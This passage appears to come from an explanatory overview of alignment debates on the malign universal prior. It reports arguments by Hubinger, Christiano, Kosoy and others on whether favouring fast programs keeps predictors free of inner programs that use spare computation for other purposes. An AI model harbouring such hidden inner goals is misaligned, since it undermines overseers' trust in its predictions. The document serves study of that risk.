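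A preference for speed doesn't guarantee honest programs either. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's argument about a program that searches for a neural network and then uses it to make predictions. Finding a faster network may take more time than the faster network saves, so the quickest program overall may use a network with spare computation that could serve other purposes. Taylor mentions Christiano's view that networks are probably safe if every step of computation has its own separate parameters, because extra computation then requires extra description. Large language models reuse the same parameters at every position in a text, so they don't meet this condition.

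If a predictor used its computing time as efficiently as possible, no program inside it could predict better with less time. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* infers that malign programs would not threaten such a predictor. Real learning algorithms are less efficient than this. Christiano now thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its resources very poorly. Kosoy disagrees, because a predictor that only reasons about the agents is not wasting resources.
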